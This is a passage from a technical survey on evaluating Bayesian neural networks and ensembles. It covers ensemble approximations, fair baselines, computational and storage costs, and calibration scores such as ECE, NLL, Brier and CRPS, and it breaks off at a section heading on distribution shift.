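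Andrew Gordon Wilson and Pavel Izmailov set out the opposing view in 2020, and Seligmann and colleagues follow it. The argument starts from the integral in the Bayesian model average, which any method limited to a few networks has to approximate with a few points. Points in the same mode tend to make similar predictions, so it is better to place them in different modes. A deep ensemble does this and amounts to an approximate posterior made of a few spikes. The X-ray example also offers some support for this view. Without weight decay, each run keeps the w₁ − w₂ of its random start, so if the starts come from the prior, the members are spread over w₁ − w₂ exactly as the posterior is.

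The disagreement is partly about what an approximation should match. Deep ensembles are hard to beat on the quality of their predictions, but they are at a disadvantage if the goal is to match the posterior. Seligmann and colleagues found that recent single-mode methods came closer than deep ensembles to reference samples from HMC on CIFAR-10. Calling ensembles Bayesian does not change a benchmark's scores, but it does affect how to interpret them. If an ensemble wins because it covers more modes, the result supports the Bayesian account, whereas a win on accuracy alone may only show that averaging any good networks reduces errors.

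### Ensembles of single-mode approximations

A single-mode Gaussian describes the shape of one mode, and a deep ensemble marks the location of several. Training a single-mode method several times from different random starts combines the two. The resulting approximate posterior is a mixture of M Gaussians with equal weights:

q(θ) = (1/M) Σ_k N(θ; m_k, Σ_k)

To predict, one draws weights from each Gaussian and averages the resulting predictions. Seligmann and colleagues call the general scheme MultiX, where X is the method, as in MultiSWAG. The scheme also applies to Monte Carlo dropout, although the components are then not Gaussian.

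Shen and colleagues compared Multi-IVON, which combines five IVON runs, with most of the methods described so far. They tested a small ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate, AdamW | 90.04 | 0.589 | 0.074 |
| Point estimate, SGD | 91.86 | 0.288 | 0.040 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.09 | 0.289 | 0.053 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 91.52 | 0.284 | 0.033 |
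| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.85 | 0.242 | 0.008 |
| SWAG | 92.45 | 0.230 | 0.024 |
| VOGN | 92.37 | 0.226 | 0.008 |
| IVON | 92.71 | 0.219 | 0.008 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 93.57 | 0.198 | 0.014 |
| Multi-IVON | 94.37 | 0.179 | 0.029 |

Multi-IVON had the best accuracy and NLL, but its ECE was more than three times that of a single IVON run. The likely cause is underconfidence, since averaging lowers confidence and a single IVON model was already well calibrated here. Going from one mode to five with IVON improved NLL by 0.040, more than the 0.019 gained by replacing the point at each of five modes with a Gaussian.

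The scheme depends on separate runs reaching different modes. Seligmann and colleagues found that ensembling generally helped but failed when they fine-tuned large language models, where every member starts from the same pretrained weights. Ensembling M members also takes M times as much training compute, so a fair comparison for a MultiX method is a deep ensemble with the same number of members.

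### The baselines a fair comparison needs

Every comparison needs a well-tuned point estimate as a baseline. In the table, changing the optimiser from AdamW to SGD lowered the NLL by 0.301, while the best method improved on SGD by only 0.109. In the same study, IVON was 11 percentage points more accurate than AdamW for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 but less than one point more accurate than SGD. Comparing only against AdamW would attribute to Bayesian inference a gain that mostly came from avoiding an unsuitable optimiser. The baseline should therefore get the same search over learning rate, weight decay and training length as the method under test.

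For methods that also change how the network trains, it helps to include a baseline that uses the trained network without averaging predictions over weight samples. For SWAG, this baseline is SWA. *Uncertainty-Aware Natural Language Inference with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2023) includes it because SWAG has to outperform SWA to justify the extra computation for the covariance. For IVON, the baseline is a single prediction with the mean weights. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, this gave an NLL of 1.284, worse than SGD's 1.083, while averaging over 64 samples gave 0.912, so the entire improvement came from averaging. On ImageNet, however, the mean weights alone accounted for most of IVON's lead over SGD in both accuracy and NLL.

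Temperature scaling is the next baseline. A method that lowers ECE but does no better than a temperature-scaled point estimate has only corrected the scale of the logits. Maddox and colleagues included temperature scaling in their comparisons, but Shen and colleagues left it out of their table, so we can't tell how much of the calibration gain it would have provided by itself. The benchmark should tune every other method's settings, such as the prior variance in Laplace or the dropout rate, on the same held-out data as the temperature. Fitting a temperature for the Bayesian methods and the ensembles is also informative, because it removes any general over- or underconfidence and leaves the differences that a single number cannot correct.

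The last method to compare is a deep ensemble, which is simple to implement, has few settings beyond those of ordinary training, and scored better on accuracy and NLL than every single-run method in the table. A method that needs less compute can be useful without beating it, but the comparison should state how many networks the ensemble contains and how much training each method received. For example, Zhang and colleagues reported an error of 20.50% on CIFAR-100 for one cyclical run with momentum and 19.72% for four separate chains of the ordinary sampler, which took four times as many epochs. When they halved the length of each chain, the error rose to 20.82%, which was worse than the single cyclical run even though that run used half as many epochs in total.

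## Working out what each method costs as models grow

The resources a method needs include training time, storage for the result, computation for every prediction and trial runs to find its settings. A method can need little of one and a lot of another. For example, *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) contrasts HMC, which does most of its computation while sampling the posterior during training, with methods that train faster but need more runs of the network for each prediction.

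### Cost formulas and an example with 8 billion weights

K is the number of weights in a network, and S is the number of weight samples whose predictions a method averages. A forward pass is one run of the network on an input. The table gives each method's approximate requirements, with training measured in ordinary training runs. Its fourth column applies the formulas with S = 10 to a network with 8 billion weights at two bytes each.

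| Method | Training runs | Numbers stored | Storage for 8 billion weights | Forward passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 1 | K | 16 GB | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | K | 16 GB | S |
| Diagonal Gaussian (variational) | 1 or more | 2K | 32 GB | S |
| SWAG with 10 saved deviations | 1, plus extra epochs | 12K | 192 GB | S |
| Stochastic gradient sampling | 1 or more | SK | 160 GB | S |
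| Deep ensemble | S | SK | 160 GB | S |
| Full-covariance Gaussian | 1, plus the curvature | K + K² | 1.3 × 10²⁰ bytes | S |

Storage for samplers and ensembles grows with S because every sample is a complete set of weights, whereas storage for a Gaussian does not depend on S. The full covariance matrix in the example has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries and would take as much space as 8 billion copies of the network. Storing half of the matrix would be enough because it is symmetric, but even half is too large to be practical.

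Daxberger and colleagues report the same pattern for a small Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. The point estimate takes 11 MB, a diagonal Gaussian 22 MB, a deep ensemble of five 55 MB, twelve samples from a cyclical sampler 132 MB, and SWAG with 40 snapshots 440 MB.

Most methods need several forward passes per prediction, usually 10 or 20 according to Daxberger and colleagues. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many passes. A language model runs once for every token it writes, so averaging ten samples at each token raises the number of passes for a 500-token answer from 500 to 5,000. Running the samples on ten machines at once shortens the wait but does not reduce the computation. Papamarkou and colleagues consider parallelism alone inadequate because even leading companies are short of processors for training a single large model.

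Making a network Bayesian can add much less computation to training than to prediction. In *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026), making a small image network Bayesian doubles its parameters from 2.25 to 4.5 million but raises the arithmetic of a forward pass only from 0.30 to 0.34 billion operations. Training uses one weight sample per step, so each step takes about 13% more arithmetic. Prediction uses 20 samples and takes 6.8 billion operations, 23 times as many as one pass of the ordinary network. IVON needs no more training memory than AdamW because both keep two running averages per weight.

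### Why Kronecker factors help and still cost

The Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation makes the covariance manageable by using the structure of a layer's gradient. For a layer with m inputs and n outputs, the gradient for one training example is the product of two vectors, the layer's input a and the gradient g with respect to its output. The layer's block of the curvature matrix is the average of aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ, where the Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The approximation averages the two parts separately:

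F ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[ggᵀ]

This would be exact if a and g were independent. It takes m² + n² numbers instead of m²n².

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, which take 34 MB at two bytes each. The full covariance of these weights would take 563 TB. A Kronecker-factored approximation stores two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, each as large as the layer, which together take 67 MB. Inverting these two factors needs about 10¹¹ operations, compared with about 5 × 10²¹ for the full matrix.

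The factors still triple the storage for a square layer, and other shapes need proportionally more, because m² + n² equals 2mn when m = n and exceeds it otherwise. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 14,336 outputs, the factors contain 3.8 times as many numbers as the weights. If every layer of the 8-billion-weight network were square, the weights and factors would take 48 GB, 50% more than a diagonal Gaussian.

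Daxberger and colleagues compared the three covariance structures using a small convolutional network trained on pictures of clothing. Predictions with 100 samples took 29.5 seconds with the diagonal, 30.6 with Kronecker factors and 62.8 with the full matrix. The average test log-likelihoods were −0.302, −0.282 and −0.285 respectively, so on familiar data the Kronecker factors predicted about as well as the full matrix in about half the time. The network was better at recognising unfamiliar images with the full matrix, ranking an unfamiliar image as more uncertain than a familiar one 87.6% of the time, compared with 83.6% with the Kronecker factors.

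### Making only some of the weights random

A last-layer Laplace approximation needs factors only for the final layer. With H inputs and C classes, they add H² + C² numbers. In the Wide ResNet this raised memory from 11 to 12 MB, and prediction took a single forward pass because the linearised formula gives the probabilities without sampling. The extra memory grows quickly with C. In a language model with H = 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the factor for the outputs alone would take 33 GB, twice as much as all 8 billion weights. A model fine-tuned to choose among four answers avoids this problem. However, *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), which tests fine-tuned language models, found that memory still grew much faster with model size for Laplace than for the other methods.

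Subnetwork Laplace can treat weights from anywhere in the network as random. It ranks the weights by their estimated variance, gives the most uncertain ones a full covariance matrix and fixes the rest at their trained values. A 16 GB covariance matrix covers about 89,000 weights, or 0.001% of the model's 8 billion. The ranking is approximate because exact variances would require the full Hessian.

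In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) found no consistent advantage in making all of a network's weights random rather than only some of them. On CIFAR-10, a Laplace approximation over only the input and output layers had 900 times fewer random weights than one over the whole network and predicted slightly better. Restricting SWAG to the input layer and the first block of layers also improved predictions and used 11 times less memory. In a small regression problem, HMC over the first hidden layer ran about seven times faster than HMC over the whole network and represented the uncertainty between data points equally well.

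When Sharma and colleagues used variational inference on CIFAR-100, the results depended on which weights were random. A point estimate had an NLL of 0.862, and making every weight random worsened it to 0.944. Making only the output layer random gave 0.933, while making the last block random as well gave 0.834. They had tuned settings for the point estimate and the fully random network but not for the partly random ones, which makes the improvement more convincing. The best subset of weights to make random differed between inference methods, so finding it takes extra tuning.

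Sharma and colleagues also prove that a network can represent any continuous conditional distribution of an n-dimensional output using only n random biases, provided they come before the last layer and the network is wide enough. In regression, a network with random weights only in the last layer lacks this flexibility, because Gaussian weights there always produce a Gaussian prediction. The theorem does not guarantee that training will produce uncertain predictions where data are missing. In the X-ray example, fixing w₂ would remove nearly all the uncertainty, because the data determine w₁ + w₂ and would then determine w₁ too.

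### Sampling in a subspace and using low-rank weights

Subspace sampling lets all the weights vary, but only along a few directions. It writes the weights as

θ = θ̄ + Pz

where θ̄ is a fixed centre, the columns of P are the chosen directions and z is a short vector, which is all the sampler has to explore. Vadera and colleagues include a version by Izmailov and colleagues (2019) that takes the directions from the path of SGD. With five directions, the 8-billion-weight network needs 96 GB for θ̄ and P, and each further sample adds only five numbers.

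A sampler moves through five dimensions far more easily than through 8 billion, so its samples are less alike, but it misses every part of the posterior outside the subspace. Each step still requires a lot of computation, because computing the likelihood of a new z means running the full network on training data. In URSABench's medium-sized tests, training with subspace sampling took 7.7 times as long as with SGD. Prediction still needs S forward passes.

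Low-rank weights can make a Bayesian network smaller than an ordinary one. *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models* (2026) describes encoders that build each weight matrix from low-rank factors and place the distribution on those factors. At rank 16, the factors of a 4,096 by 4,096 layer have 131,072 entries. Storing a mean and a scale for each entry takes 262,144 numbers, 1.6% as many as the original layer has weights. However, every sampled weight matrix then has rank at most 16, which may be too restrictive for the task. Papamarkou and colleagues argue that Bayesian networks need not be large, citing similar savings of up to four times fewer parameters than in an ordinary network.

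### Ensemble members that share weights

Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, reduce the cost of an ensemble by letting its members share most of their weights. Each member i multiplies a shared matrix W, entry by entry, by its own matrix of rank one:

W_i = W ∘ r_i s_iᵀ

For a layer with m inputs and n outputs, the vectors r_i and s_i have one entry per input and one per output, respectively, so M members need mn + M(m + n) parameters instead of Mmn. With four members and a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, this adds 0.2% to the parameters of a single member. In a ResNet-32, which has much smaller layers, the increase was 10%, compared with 300% for four separate networks.

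The network multiplies the layer's input by r_i, applies W and multiplies the result by s_i, so it never has to construct W_i. If each input appears M times in a batch, all members make their predictions in one pass. Wen and colleagues report that four members predicted three times as fast as an ordinary ensemble. Applying W still takes M times as much arithmetic as in a single network, so this gain depends on the processor having spare capacity. Each member trains on only 1/M of every batch unless the user enlarges the batch.

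BatchEnsemble members have so few weights of their own that they may hardly differ. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026). The NLL was 0.237 for a single network, 0.230 for BatchEnsemble, 0.210 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.152 for a deep ensemble. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of disagreement between members, was 0.002 for BatchEnsemble and 0.037 for the deep ensemble. On severely corrupted images, the divergence rose to 0.176 for the deep ensemble but only to 0.008 for BatchEnsemble. In a smaller test on MNIST, the BatchEnsemble members had nearly identical weights and almost always predicted the same class.

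Wen and colleagues reported that BatchEnsemble was competitive with ordinary ensembles. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the difference in results largely to scale, because the earlier experiments used wider and deeper networks and trained them for 250 to 375 epochs instead of 75. BatchEnsemble may therefore do better in larger networks, but a benchmark should still report how much the members disagree, because a useful ensemble and a good single network can have similar accuracy.

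### Distilling an ensemble into one network

Distillation trains a single network, the student, to reproduce the average prediction of an ensemble or a set of posterior samples. If the student has the same architecture as one member, it stores K numbers and needs one forward pass per prediction, however large S was. Training takes more computation in total, because the user has to produce the ensemble or samples first.

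Vadera and colleagues distilled stochastic gradient HMC samples into students of the same architecture for six combinations of dataset and network. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, this made prediction 50 times faster. But an ordinary SGD network needs no more computation for prediction than the student, and it had a better NLL in four of the six cases. On ImageNet, the student's NLL was 1.086, compared with 0.962 for SGD. The clearest success was a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, where the student's NLL was 1.088, compared with 1.302 for SGD and 1.222 for the samples it had learned from. Larger students often perform better, according to earlier work that Vadera and colleagues cite, but they save less computation.

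Like any point estimate, a student that outputs only average probabilities cannot separate data uncertainty from knowledge uncertainty. One extension also trains students to predict other posterior averages. If these include the average entropy of the samples' predictions, the student can separate the two.

### Reporting cost fairly

Parameter and operation counts are the same on every machine, but they do not determine how long a method takes, so a table comparing methods should give measured times, with the hardware and batch size. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) lists parameters, memory, training time per epoch and prediction time for 13 single-network methods, measured on an Nvidia V100 processor with 32 GB and a batch size of 128. An ordinary network takes 36 seconds per epoch to train and 52 seconds to predict. DUQ takes 248 seconds per epoch to train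 but predicts just as fast, while DAEDL takes 37 seconds per epoch to train and 264 seconds to predict. The table should therefore list training and prediction times separately. It should also include total training time, because methods may need different numbers of epochs.

Training times are hard to compare across machines, so Vadera and colleagues suggest dividing each method's time by that of SGD on the same hardware. This ratio still depends on the size of the task. On MNIST, HMC took slightly less time than SGD because the small network and all the data fitted on one processor, but HMC loses this advantage with large models.

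A report also has to specify what its measurements include. Papamarkou and colleagues call SWAG's extra computation negligible because the method reuses the training path. But Daxberger and colleagues measured almost twice the ordinary training time and more than ten times the ordinary prediction time. Their figures include updating the batch normalisation statistics and averaging 30 samples per prediction.

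For prediction, the useful measurements are latency (the time from an input to its result) and peak memory. The storage formulas give only a lower limit for peak memory. Fifty copies of a WideResNet-28-10, which has about 36.5 million weights, take 7.3 GB at four bytes per weight, but Vadera and colleagues could run only 12 of the 50 on a small device with 8 GB of memory.

Tables comparing compute usually omit tuning, which can reverse the ranking of methods. Suppose that finding the learning rate and weight decay takes 20 ordinary training runs. A deep ensemble of five can reuse the best settings and needs four more runs, for a total of 24. A variational method that takes twice as long per run and needs 40 trials because of its additional settings takes the equivalent of 80 ordinary runs. If good settings were already known, the ensemble would take five runs and the variational method the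 equivalent of two. Daxberger and colleagues tried eight learning rates for SWAG on CIFAR-10, each of which required a separate SWAG run. The prior variance of a Laplace approximation takes less compute to tune because it can be changed without retraining the network. A fair report gives the number of trials for each method and the compute used per trial.

These measurements also help to choose the baselines. Papamarkou and colleagues argue that if uncertainty estimates take more computation than a point estimate, the extra computation might be better used to make the model more accurate. A benchmark should therefore compare an ensemble of five networks with both one of its members and a larger single network that uses as much computation per prediction as the whole ensemble.

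## Scoring predictions on data like the training data

A benchmark usually starts with held-out test examples from the same source as the training data. These are the easiest conditions for a model, so a method that gives poor probabilities here is unlikely to do better elsewhere. The choice of score still matters a great deal, because common scores can rank different methods best, and a method can lower its ECE while its predictions get worse.

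### Scores for classification

Take a test set of n examples and C classes. For example i, the model gives class c the probability p_i(c), the true class is y_i and the predicted class is ŷ_i. The notation 1[…] stands for one if the statement in brackets is true and zero if it is false. Three scores follow directly:

accuracy = (1/n) Σ_i 1[ŷ_i = y_i]

NLL = −(1/n) Σ_i log p_i(y_i)

Brier score = (1/(nC)) Σ_i Σ_c (1[y_i = c] − p_i(c))²

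Accuracy does not measure how large the probabilities are. NLL depends only on the probability of the true class and has no upper limit. One example whose true class received a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ adds 23 to the sum, as much as 33 examples with a probability of 0.5, so a few very confident mistakes can determine which method has the better NLL. The Brier score uses the whole vector of probabilities and is bounded, which limits the influence of any single example. Some implementations do not divide the Brier score by the number of classes, C, so their scores are 1,000 times larger on ImageNet.

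NLL also partly measures accuracy. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2020) compared many ensembling methods on image data and found a correlation above 0.86 between log-likelihood and accuracy. A method may therefore have a better NLL only because it makes fewer mistakes.

To compute ECE, one sorts the predictions by confidence into M bins B₁, …, B_M, typically of equal width. With acc(B_m) for the share of correct predictions in a bin and conf(B_m) for their average confidence,

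ECE = Σ_m (|B_m|/n) |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

signed ECE = Σ_m (|B_m|/n) (acc(B_m) − conf(B_m))

Seligmann and colleagues proposed the signed version because ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A negative value means the model is mostly overconfident.

### Three models with the same accuracy

Suppose three models each make 100 predictions in a two-class problem, and each gets 80 right. Model A has a confidence of 0.99 in every prediction, and model B has a confidence of 0.80 in every prediction. Model C has a confidence of 0.95 in 60 predictions, of which 57 are correct, and 0.575 in the other 40, of which 23 are correct.

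| Model | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score | Calibration part of Brier | Refinement part of Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.929 | 0.196 | 0.036 | 0.160 |
| B | 0.80 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.160 |
| C | 0.80 | 0 | 0.392 | 0.126 | 0 | 0.126 |

The last two columns divide the Brier score into calibration error and refinement error. Refinement error is the score that remains after replacing each stated confidence with the share of correct answers among the items that received that confidence. For model A, replacing 0.99 with 0.80 removes a calibration error of (0.99 − 0.80)² = 0.036 and leaves a refinement error of 0.160.

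Models B and C are both perfectly calibrated on these items, but B gives its right and wrong answers the same confidence. Someone with time to check 40 answers would find 17 of the 20 mistakes by checking the ones on which C is less confident. With B, they would have to choose at random and would find eight on average. Calibration alone therefore does not show that a model's uncertainty is useful. NLL and the Brier score are better for C because it separates the easy items from the hard ones, while ECE is zero for both models.

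### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who knows the true probability cannot improve the expected score by stating a different one. It is strictly proper if every other statement makes the expected score worse. For a yes–no outcome with true probability q and stated probability p, the expected NLL is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

Its slope with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q. The expected Brier score is

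q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is also lowest at p = q. Both rules are strictly proper. Accuracy is proper but not strictly so, because every p on the same side of 0.5 leads to the same prediction. The average absolute error |1[y = 1] − p| looks much like the Brier score but is improper. If q is 0.8, stating 0.8 gives an expected error of 0.32, while stating 1 gives 0.20, so this rule rewards overconfidence.

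ECE is not proper either. Suppose that the true probabilities of a correct answer in the two groups are 0.95 and 0.575, and that models B and C are tested on 100 new items, again 60 of the first type and 40 of the second. By chance, the number of correct answers in each group will differ a little from 57 and 23. ECE adds up the two groups' absolute deviations for C, but for B the groups share a bin, so a surplus in one can cancel a shortfall in the other. C's ECE can therefore never be lower than B's, and it averages about 0.038, against 0.028 for B, even though only C distinguishes between the groups.

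In the extreme case, a model that ignores its input and always predicts the class frequencies has an ECE close to zero on any large test set from the same source.

### How ECE depends on bins and sample size

If a bin contains both overconfident and underconfident predictions, their errors cancel. Take 50 predictions with confidence 0.82, of which 36 are correct, and 50 with confidence 0.88, of which 49 are correct. With ten equal bins, all 100 fall between 0.8 and 0.9, where the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.85, so the ECE is zero. With 20 bins, the two groups fall into different bins and the ECE is 0.10. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) mentions both this problem and the opposite one, sampling error in each bin's averages.

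Sampling error raises ECE, because the absolute value turns every chance deviation into a positive number. For a perfectly calibrated model with confidence p, the expected absolute gap between accuracy and confidence in a bin of m examples is about √(2p(1 − p)/(πm)). If such a model's confidences are all near 0.8 and 1,000 test examples fill 15 bins equally, its expected ECE is 0.039. With 10,000 examples this falls to 0.012, but using 100 bins raises it to 0.032. If the confidences are near 0.99 instead, the expected ECE with 1,000 examples and 15 bins is 0.010. Two perfectly calibrated methods can therefore get different ECE values because one is more accurate, and Ashukha and colleagues warn that the bias may differ between models.

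The number of bins should therefore grow with the test set, but more slowly. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the bias of a squared version of the score becomes negligible under this condition, and cites a proposal to make the number of bins proportional to the cube root of the sample size. The cube root is 10 for 1,000 examples and about 22 for 10,000. The best number of bins also rose with sample size in simulations in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026), which estimates calibration from very limited feedback.

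The score also depends on where the bins are placed. An accurate network makes most of its predictions with confidence close to one, so equal-width bins at lower confidence may be almost empty, as *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) points out. Bins with equal numbers of examples avoid this problem but don't make the score reliable. Ashukha and colleagues tested a variant of the score that uses such bins, covers all classes and ignores probabilities below a threshold. On CIFAR-100, its ranking of methods changed with the threshold and the number of bins.

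Ordinary ECE also checks only the top class. Full calibration requires the whole vector of probabilities to be right, and dividing the space of these vectors into bins quickly becomes impractical as the number of classes grows. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a classifier trained to predict the label from the model's probabilities. Many other estimators exist, but according to *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025), it is unclear how to identify the best one for a finite dataset. At a minimum, a benchmark should use the same bins for every method and report the number of bins and the size of the test set.

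The signed ECE doesn't depend on the choice of bins, because they drop out of the formula and leave overall accuracy minus average confidence. However, overconfidence on some predictions can cancel underconfidence on others. If 50 predictions have confidence 0.95 and another 50 have confidence 0.65, and 40 are correct in each group, accuracy and average confidence are both 0.80. The signed ECE is zero, while the ordinary ECE is 0.15. Seligmann and colleagues found that such cancellation is rare, since most of their models were overconfident or underconfident on nearly all predictions, but they always report both versions. If the two have the same absolute value, the errors in all bins have the same sign.

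### Scores for regression

In regression, the model predicts a number, and a Bayesian method gives a probability distribution over its possible values. NLL still applies, with the predicted density at the true value in place of a class probability. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the cumulative distribution F instead, where F(z) is the predicted probability that the outcome is at most z. For a true outcome y,

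CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent draws from the predicted distribution. For each threshold z, the integrand is a Brier score for the yes–no question of whether the outcome is at most z, so CRPS is proper for the same reason. The second form is convenient for Bayesian methods, because one can estimate it from samples without a formula for the density. Lower values are better, and for a prediction without any uncertainty CRPS equals the absolute error.

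CRPS penalizes confident mistakes less severely than NLL. Suppose a Gaussian prediction has mean 10 and the outcome is 12. With a standard deviation of 2, the CRPS is 1.20 and the NLL is 2.11. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the CRPS rises to 1.94, just below the absolute error of 2, while the NLL rises to 199. A single such case can dominate an average NLL. However, CRPS has the units of the outcome, so averaging it over datasets with different scales gives most weight to the dataset with the largest scale.

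Interval coverage is the regression counterpart of calibration. A model's 90% intervals should contain about 90% of the outcomes. Seligmann and colleagues repeat this check at M confidence levels ρ_m and average the gaps:

QCE = (1/M) Σ_m |p_obs(ρ_m) − ρ_m|

where p_obs(ρ_m) is the share of outcomes inside the intervals of level ρ_m. If 90% intervals contain only 78% of the outcomes, the gap at that level is 0.12. Without the absolute value, the sum is again negative for overconfident models, whose intervals are too narrow.

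Coverage has the same weakness as ECE. A model can ignore its input, always predict the range that contained the middle 90% of the training outcomes, and achieve nearly perfect coverage for 90% intervals. A report on coverage therefore also needs the average interval width or the CRPS.

### Fitting a temperature

The usual way to fit the temperature T is to choose the value with the lowest NLL on held-out examples. With α = 1/T and logits z_i(c), the quantity to minimise is

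L(α) = (1/n) Σ_i [log Σ_c exp(α z_i(c)) − α z_i(y_i)]

This is a convex function of α, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Its slope is the average difference between the mean logit under the model's own probabilities and the logit of the true class. If the slope is positive, α is too large and the model is overconfident. One can therefore find the minimum by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

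Model A's logit is log(0.99/0.01) = 4.60, and its best temperature is 3.31. This temperature lowers the logit to 1.39 and the confidence to 0.80, which turns model A into model B and reduces its NLL from 0.929 to 0.500. No temperature could turn model A into model C, because all of model A's logits are the same size.

An untempered point estimate is therefore a weak baseline for a Bayesian method. A method with an NLL of 0.55 on the same items would appear far better than model A, but fitting a single temperature would be enough for model A to beat it. Ashukha and colleagues argue that comparing log-likelihoods at unsuitable temperatures can produce an arbitrary ranking, so they fitted a temperature for every method before comparing NLL. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a single network had an NLL of 0.150. With ten weight samples, variational inference had 0.144 and a Kronecker-factored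 Laplace approximation 0.153, so neither differed much from the point estimate. SWAG was better, with 0.139, and a deep ensemble of ten networks had 0.112. The pattern was similar for two other residual networks. For VGG16, an older design without residual connections, variational inference was still clearly better than the point estimate, with 0.184 against 0.223.

Bayesian methods and ensembles need a temperature as well. Ashukha and colleagues ran each member of a deep ensemble on a different random crop of the image. On ImageNet, this worsened the ensemble's log-likelihood without tempering but improved it with tempering. The temperature should be fitted to the averaged prediction rather than to each member separately. The logarithms of the averaged probabilities can serve as logits for this. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) cites earlier findings that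 an ensemble of individually calibrated networks can be underconfident.

Ashukha and colleagues split the test set at random into halves, fit the temperature on each half and compute the scores on the other. They average the results over five random splits, which reduces the noise from any one split. Setting aside training examples to fit the temperature would leave less data for training and make the results hard to compare with published ones.

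### CalArena and correcting confidence after training

Temperature scaling is one of many ways to correct a trained model's probabilities. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compares about 20 of them in each of its main benchmarks. It contains nearly 2,000 experiments, grouped into seven benchmarks, and each experiment consists of one model's predictions on one dataset. Most of the data are tables of measurements. Only 41 experiments use images, and eight of those use ImageNet. Each method learns its correction from a validation set and is scored on a test set.

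The main score is the improvement in the Brier score. No function applied to a model's probabilities can lower their refinement error, since it adds no information about the input. Any improvement must therefore come from better calibration, and a correction that makes easy and hard items harder to tell apart reduces the improvement. This makes the Brier score a good measure of corrections to one model, but when two different models are compared, a lower Brier score may reflect better refinement.

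The best corrections for two-class problems were smooth functions with two or three parameters. One of them, Platt scaling, multiplies the logit by a constant and adds a second constant. With more classes, the best method on average was structured matrix scaling, which replaces each logit with a linear combination of all the logits and penalises large coefficients. The table gives average changes over the 20 multiclass image experiments outside ImageNet. Positive numbers are improvements.

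| Correction | Parameters for C classes | Brier score | ECE | Accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 0.041 | 0.086 | 0 |
| Vector scaling (a factor and an offset per class) | 2C | 0.048 | 0.085 | 0.6 |
| Structured matrix scaling | C(C + 1) | 0.052 | 0.089 | 0.8 |
| Matrix scaling without the penalty | C(C + 1) | −0.101 | −0.042 | −4.4 |
| Histogram binning, equal-frequency | depends on the number of bins | −0.051 | 0.067 | −10.9 |

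Temperature scaling achieved about four-fifths of the best method's improvement in the Brier score. On ImageNet, structured matrix scaling would have needed about a million parameters and was too slow to run. The best method there mixed the temperature-scaled prediction with the original one and a uniform distribution. Tabular models had less room for improvement. On the two-class problems with classical models, the best correction beat about 60% of its competitors, while leaving the probabilities unchanged beat about 50%.

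Histogram binning replaces each probability with the observed frequency in its bin, and its results confirm that ECE can mislead. On those same two-class problems, the version with equal-frequency bins ranked first of 20 on ECE and last on the Brier score. On ImageNet, it improved ECE by 0.028, but accuracy fell by 73.7 percentage points, probably because it bins each class separately and uses only ten bins. Each class is the right answer for about one image in 1,000, but its top bin contains a tenth of all images, so even an obvious example gets a probability of only about 1% for its class. About 100 other classes get similar probabilities, which makes the right class hard to identify from the corrected output.

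Berta and colleagues used fixed settings for every method, so some methods might do better with tuning. They also did not test language models. Their image results suggest that vector scaling or structured matrix scaling would be harder for a Bayesian method to beat than temperature scaling, at least when there are enough validation examples to fit the extra parameters.

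## Testing on shifted, unfamiliar and manipulated inputs

A deployed classifier will receive inputs unlike those in its test set. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner, a technician may upload an image of the wrong body part, or someone may deliberately alter an image to change the diagnosis. Researchers use "robustness" for good behaviour in any of these cases, but each case needs its own test.

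A test for distribution shift uses labelled inputs from changed conditions, such as the new scanner, that still belong to the training classes. It uses the same metrics as a test on familiar data. A test of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection uses inputs from outside the training distribution, which often belong to none of the training classes. No predicted class can be right for an input that belongs to none of them, so the test measures whether the model is more uncertain about OOD inputs than about familiar ones. An adversarial test searches for the most harmful change to each input within a fixed limit. The evaluator has to repeat this search for every model, because the most harmful change depends on the model's weights.

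A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. If 1% of the permitted small changes to each image cause an error, the model has 99% accuracy under random changes and 0% under the worst ones. Temperature scaling can also improve calibration without changing entropy-based OOD detection. With two classes, it never changes which of two inputs has the higher entropy, even when it lowers ECE from 0.19 to zero, as it did for model A in the previous section.

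### Synthetic shifts and the limits of temperature scaling

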